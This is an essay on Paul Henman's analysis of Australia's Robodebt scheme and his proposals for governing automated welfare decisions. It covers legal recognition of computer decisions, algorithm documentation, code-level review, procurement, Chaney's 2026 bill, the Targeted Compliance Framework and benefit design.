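Henman's submission to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme appears in its *Published Submissions*. In July 2023 his research centre, the ADM+S Centre, held an event on the lessons of the scheme. The programme, *After Robodebt* (2023), gave him the topic of public service culture and assigned IT systems to another speaker. The University of Queensland lists his 2025 article in the Australian Journal of Social Issues, *Robodebt cultures and useful idiots: why Robodebt was not a techno-failure*.

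That denial seems to contradict the 2017 paper, in which Henman found that the algorithm misapplied the law. The two are consistent if a technical failure means that a machine does not do what its designers wanted. Officials wanted averaging, and the program did it. The averaging was unlawful, but a clerk who did it by hand would have broken the same law. The denial would be too strong if it also covered the double-counted employers, since there is no sign that anyone wanted to count one job twice and better software could have prevented it.

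The 2017 paper also needs a small correction. Henman asked whether the algorithm performed "as intended, or as publicly described" and answered no, without separating the two questions. Later evidence suggests that the averaging did perform as intended and that the public description misled people.

Technology still contributed greatly to the scale of the harm. Centrelink was sending about 20,000 letters a week around the end of 2016, which it could hardly have done if an officer had checked each mismatch by hand. Henman wrote in 2017 that algorithms are both technical and social, and that the two sides are difficult to separate. On that view, it is less useful to ask whether the failure was technical than to ask which part of it somebody could have stopped.

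Testing, the first remedy for anyone who blames the algorithm, might not have stopped Robodebt. A trial on one casual worker whose fortnightly pay was already on file would have exposed the averaging error, but officials who left legal advice out of a cabinet proposal could have left out a bad test result too. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) seem to recognise this in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*. Although their title focuses on the algorithm, they think the best protection against such systems is a strong culture of ethics and accountability in institutions.

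The social policy scholar Whiteford (2021) calls Robodebt a policy failure and a "fiasco". In the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he points out that since 1980 Australia had amended its social security law more than 20 times to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. Governments had thus spent decades promoting the irregular earnings that averaging misstates. Whiteford spotted the mistake in 2017 but thought at the time that officials couldn't possibly have made it. His diagnosis suggests that people who know the benefit system should examine a proposal before ministers approve it. Such a review would probably have stopped Robodebt if the reviewers had been told about the averaging.

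Other accounts focus on the officials. Graycar and Masters (2021), in *A failure of artificial intelligence*, call the process malign and say it was meant, directly or collaterally, to harm and stigmatise welfare recipients. Justice Murphy, who approved the first settlement that year, said that one should usually choose a stuff-up over a conspiracy as an explanation, and he was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful.

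Later evidence makes a simple stuff-up hard to believe, because some officials knew of the legal problem and hid it, but it doesn't show that they wanted to hurt anyone. A summary of the Royal Commission's report, released by Australia's foreign affairs department, suggests a more ordinary motive, describing public servants who went to great lengths to oblige ministers seeking savings. Using evidence given to the Royal Commission, Hannah and Botterill argue in *Ignoring harm, saving face* that strategic ignorance, where senior people avoid learning things they would then have to act on, helped to keep the scheme going.

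If concealment and wilful ignorance were the main problem, prevention depends on making legal advice hard to suppress and holding individuals accountable for suppressing it. The Royal Commission's recommendations tend to support this approach. Of the 57, the largest group, 13, concerns government lawyers and their advice, while only two come under automated decision-making and another two deal with data exchange between agencies.

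Power to Persuade's *Efficiency isn't enough* gives the broadest explanation, tracing Robodebt to decades of New Public Management, the movement to run government more like a business. This is plausible as background, but it can't explain much by itself, because the same reforms reached many other agencies and most of them did not issue hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts.

A cultural diagnosis also makes it least obvious what a government should do. In the preface to the Royal Commission's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes wrote that Australia would get a public service strong enough to prevent another Robodebt only if its governments wanted one, since leaders set the culture. The researchers Daniel Casey and Maria Maley checked what the heads of all 113 federal agencies told their staff about Robodebt in the six months after the report came out. A quarter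 of public servants had heard nothing from their agency head, according to the ANU Policy Brief's *Making sense of Robodebt’s failures is key to cultural reform*.

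## How does Henman think automated welfare decisions should be governed?

Henman had published most of his ideas on governing automated decisions before the Royal Commission reported. They appear in three papers, from 2017, 2019 and 2022, and concern individual decisions, the software that makes them, the purchase of that software, and the benefits themselves. He describes them briefly and leaves the legal details open. Australian law on the subject was unsettled in early December 2026.

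### Making a computer's decision count

In the 2019 Centre for Policy Futures submission, Henman asked states to give computer decisions the same legal status as human ones, so that people could have them reviewed, appeal them and get redress. He had observed that, in law, a computer's output sometimes does not count as a decision, which leaves nothing to appeal. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court considered a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive some of the interest on a taxpayer's debt. Two of the three judges held that the letter did not record a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one.

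To get around this problem, federal Acts typically provide that a nominated person is taken to have made the automated system's decision, according to guidance from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026), which drafts the government's bills. That person is usually the minister, the head of the agency or the agency itself.

Henman also wanted a "clear chain of responsibility" for every digital decision. The drafters' solution provides one on paper, but a minister who is legally responsible for a million decisions may know nothing about the rule that produced them. It would be more useful to record who specified the rule, who checked it against the Act and who approved it, which a royal commission had to find out for Robodebt.

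The submission also calls for a right to an explanation, regardless of how much of the decision is automated. Henman doubted that Europe's General Data Protection Regulation provided one. He cited Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, who argued in 2017 that it gave people no right to an explanation of a specific decision and did not apply when a computer merely informed an official's decision. In 2025 the European Court of Justice read the regulation more generously on the right to an explanation, ruling that people can ask how an automated process actually used their data to reach a result. The limit on decisions that a computer merely informs matters a great deal in welfare, where an official may approve a score they cannot explain.

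### Publishing how the software works

In 2017 Henman proposed that every government algorithm have public documentation, such as flow charts and database specifications, that sets out its purpose, assumptions and data. At the very least, he wanted outsiders to have access to high-level code with the programmers' comments. A flow chart for Robodebt would have needed to show that the system divided a year's income by 26 when it had no fortnightly figures, and any welfare lawyer could have seen what was wrong with that.

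Documentation can expose a bad rule, but someone also needs the power to stop it. Journalists had worked out the averaging by early 2017, and Henman explained it in the same paper, but the scheme continued for two more years.

Governments also can't document systems they haven't identified. In *Automated Decision-Making in NSW*, funded by the state's Ombudsman, Weatherall, Henman and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which systems the state and local governments of New South Wales were using. They surveyed public servants until October 2023, searched websites, annual reports and procurement data, and interviewed officials for a few case studies. They included any system that made, recommended or helped with a decision affecting people, whether or not it used artificial intelligence, but left out clinical decisions and purely internal business.

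| Survey result | State departments and agencies | Local councils |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contacted | 206 | 128 |
| Responded | 77 | 35 |
| Reported using or planning systems | 46 | 14 |
| Systems reported | 136 | 77 |

Nearly a third of the systems were still being planned, developed or trialled. State bodies often used theirs to check compliance, and one system helped to classify prison inmates. Officials were mostly still involved in the decisions, though Weatherall and colleagues thought further automation was "a short step away".

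These figures are a minimum because two-thirds of the bodies didn't respond. The Ombudsman's list had grown to 275 systems by March 2024, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024). Cyber Daily's *NSW public sector using or developing over 275 ADM and AI tools* (2024) mentions another 702 potential tools. The totals also depend on what public servants count as one system, so they are a poor guide to how many people are affected. According to FST Media, the Ombudsman agreed with the researchers that voluntary reporting alone would not keep such a list complete.

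From 10 December 2026, a federal duty requires privacy policies to include key details of how an organisation uses automated decisions, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) explains. In May 2026 the privacy regulator, the OAIC, was still gathering views for its guidance, including on the form of disclosure and on systems run by third parties (*ADM Issues Paper*, 2026).

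This duty falls well short of what Henman proposed. Centrelink could truthfully have said in a privacy policy that it used tax records to identify overpayments, without mentioning averaging. Fuller documentation would cost more, because agencies would have to update it whenever the software changed. It could also help people evade fraud checks by revealing what triggers them. That risk is a reason to keep some detection rules confidential, but it hardly justifies hiding how an agency calculates a payment or a debt, since the calculation is supposed to follow public law.

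### Challenging the rule behind many decisions

In the 2022 paper, Henman proposed extending review and appeal rights from individual decisions to the code that "structurally" produces bad ones. Suppose a program uses an unlawful formula to raise false debts against 10,000 people, and 500 of them appeal and win. The tribunal cancels those 500 debts, but the other 9,500 remain and the program keeps using the formula. If someone could challenge the formula itself, a ruling that it was unlawful would require the agency to stop using it and identify everyone it had affected.

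Terry Carney, a scholar of social security law who sat on the tribunal that heard Centrelink appeals, ruled against several Robodebt debts in 2017. An appeal would have produced a public ruling, but the department neither appealed nor changed the program. Carney, whose chapter *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) concerns the rights of marginalised people, argues that remedies for individuals miss systemic harm.

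The objection is largely right, but individual cases sometimes have wider effects. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for a debt in November 2019, when it was about to lose a Federal Court case brought by one former student, Deanna Amato. Amato had lawyers from Victoria Legal Aid, though, and most people with a Centrelink debt never get to the Federal Court.

Henman suggests that existing independent review bodies could also review the code. A wider remit might not be enough, since officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examined the whole Robodebt scheme in 2017 and cleared it. A body reviewing code would need lawyers and programmers who could compare the formula with the Act themselves, and somebody would need the authority to suspend the program during the review.

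Such staff are expensive, but so is hearing thousands of nearly identical appeals. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. If appeals keep getting easier to write, deciding a question once for all the appeals that raise it will save tribunals more time.

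The proposal works best for written rules. A machine-learning model may contain no single line that breaks the law, so a reviewer would have to run many cases through it and look for patterns, such as worse results for people born overseas. The reviewer might show that the model treats a group unfairly but not which individuals would have got a different result from a fair model.

### Buying software and checking it in advance

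Henman argued in 2019 that states should not use commercial systems to automate decisions unless the public can scrutinise the algorithms or somebody independent can verify them. Independent verification lets a company keep its code secret from competitors while an auditor examines it. Some suppliers may still charge more or refuse to bid. But if an agency accepts a contract that bars all scrutiny, it may be unable to tell an appeal tribunal why it cut off somebody's payment.

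In 2022 Henman set out four priorities for social policy research: commercial influence, co-design, legal and policy innovation, and universalism alongside personalisation. On commercial influence, he wanted scholars to watch how technology and consultancy firms enter social policy through opaque relationships with agencies, as they had earlier watched outsourcing.

Most of Henman's legal proposals help people after a decision has gone wrong. The public law scholar Yee-Fui Ng argues for managerial controls inside agencies, which can catch a bad rule before it affects anyone. Ng's *Combatting the Code* (2025) compares how different countries regulate automated government decisions.

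Henman has also worked on prevention. He is involved in the Trauma-Informed AI Assessment Toolkit, which is meant to help organisations consider people who have experienced trauma when they assess AI systems. The toolkit was the subject of a 2024 report and was released in 2026. In 2025 he published an analysis of Queensland's framework for assessing AI risks.

An internal check costs much less than a class action, and it can draw on staff who know the benefit and its claimants. But it works only if managers act on the findings, and the officials behind Robodebt failed to act on the 2014 legal advice. Internal controls are therefore a poor substitute for outside review, though they could greatly reduce the number of cases that need it.

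### What the federal government has done

The Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in government and a body to monitor them, and the government accepted both in 2023. In July 2026, the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* assigned the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, to develop a framework for federal agencies. The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules* reported that the industry minister, Tim Ayres, had promised transparency and a clear code of practice across the public service. An article published by ADM+S, Henman's research centre, noted that the Royal Commission had recommended such regulation three years earlier.

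Announcing the framework as an AI priority is risky because some of the most harmful systems contain no AI. Robodebt required little more than division and subtraction. A Senate committee noted in the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* that automated decisions predate artificial intelligence and raise many of the same concerns. The government's wording does, however, cover automated decisions generally.

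On 7 September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a rival scheme, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026. It would implement both recommendations, as The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports. A machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks parliament, lists these main provisions:

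- Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating a significant administrative action.
- They generally could not automate discretionary judgements, though the bill specifies exceptions.
- People would get notice of an automated decision and a meaningful explanation.
- Officials would be able to override high-risk systems.
- The Commonwealth Ombudsman would have powers to review and audit systems, and there would be a public register of them.

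The register and the audits are close to what Henman proposed in 2017 and 2022, though how close depends on how much detail agencies would have to publish and whether an audit could stop a program. Even a register entry giving only a system's name and purpose would be an improvement. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) reports that at least 23 federal agencies use automated decisions and only four say so explicitly on their websites.

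To limit the cost, *Automated Decision-Making in Government* (Chaney, 2026), the policy paper behind the bill, proposes minimal requirements that depend on risk, so a program that sends appointment reminders would need much less paperwork than one that cancels payments.

The bill is unlikely to become law soon. It was introduced and had its second reading speech on 7 September, but OPAX records no progress since then, and the government will probably not support it. In September Rowland's spokesperson said the department was still consulting so that its own framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable".

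Chaney's main example was aged care, where for most of a year an automated tool determined how much support older people received at home, and staff could not change a result they believed was wrong. After complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, the government allowed corrections, but only of results that were "clearly incorrect".

If staff defer to computers, as Henman told the UN inquiry, an official's power to override one might make little difference. In aged care, however, people with decades of experience were disputing the results, according to Chaney, and the rules, rather than deference, prevented corrections. A whistleblower had described similar orders under Robodebt. Deference is likely to be a bigger problem when results are only slightly wrong, since they look plausible and a "clearly incorrect" test would also let them through. Agencies could measure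 deference by recording how often officials override a system and then checking a sample of the cases they left alone.

In June 2026 the University of Technology Sydney published an article on a bill to change the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. The article accepted that humans aren't always better than machines at making decisions, but objected that the bill would wind back many of the protections that usually apply to a human's decision. Winding back those protections is the reverse of what Henman asked for in 2019, and the bill came from the same government that was promising a framework for fair automated decisions.

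### The Targeted Compliance Framework

The Targeted Compliance Framework enforces the obligations of unemployed people on benefits. Jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements can have their payments suspended, collect demerit points and eventually lose money. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that agencies had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. Parliament had changed the law in 2022 to give decision-makers discretion over whether to cancel, but the automated process kept cancelling payments without anyone exercising that discretion.

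Henman's 2019 remark that code becomes "de facto policy and law" fits this case better than it fits Robodebt. Officials wanted the unlawful rule used in Robodebt, whereas here the software kept applying an old rule for more than two years after the legislature had replaced it.

The government began suspending the most severe penalties in 2024. They were due to resume in the last week of October 2026, according to *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026). The employment department said it was putting in place "necessary IT changes" and "improved guidance and training". Advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unfair and unlawful decisions.

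The department's measures are managerial controls, and they may well work. Guidance and training are reasonable remedies if officials now have a discretion they didn't previously use. But outsiders have to rely on the department's assurance that the measures work. Henman's 2017 proposal would let them see on a flow chart where an official considers a jobseeker's circumstances before a payment stops. His 2022 proposal would let a review body test that step before anyone else lost a payment. Appeals alone would be a weak safeguard, because a jobseeker whose payment the system had cancelled in 2023 had no obvious way of knowing that the law required somebody to consider her case.

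### Changing the benefit

Even a perfectly lawful and transparent program can carry out a harsh policy. Henman's remaining proposals therefore concern the design of benefits.

Henman made co-design the first of his priorities in 2022. Agencies usually build technology for their own purposes and for "imagined users", who tend to be educated, middle-class and white. He wants recipients to help design both the technology and the policy, and he wants researchers to ask them first which technologies they need. He points to disabled people, who have long created their own technologies. Co-design can correct ignorance about recipients' lives, but it doesn't let them stop a government determined to save money at their expense.

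Universalism means covering everyone, or nearly everyone, with the same scheme. In 2019 Henman recommended combining it with targeting, so that everybody is covered but to different degrees. He argued that schemes only for the poor divide society into "us" and "them" and become poor services. By 2022 he also worried that if personalisation gives every claimant different rules and services, people find it harder to understand what others experience, much as they do with personalised search results. One objection to universalism is that paying people who don't need the money leaves less for those who do, a problem Henman's mixed model reduces but doesn't remove.

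His most specific proposal is a minimum income that the state could not reduce as a penalty for missed appointments or other non-compliance. The state would instead use incentives to encourage the behaviour it wanted. He distinguishes this from a universal basic income because people would still have to pass the ordinary eligibility tests. Supporters of sanctions could reply that some people will ignore an obligation that carries no penalty. A government would also have to find money for the incentives or set the minimum lower to pay for them.

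A minimum benefit would limit the harm from automated errors that nobody has discovered yet. A jobseeker wrongly given demerit points could still buy food while she disputed them. But a minimum would not protect someone whom a program wrongly classified as ineligible, and it would not have helped the many former recipients pursued under Robodebt, because they were no longer receiving a benefit.
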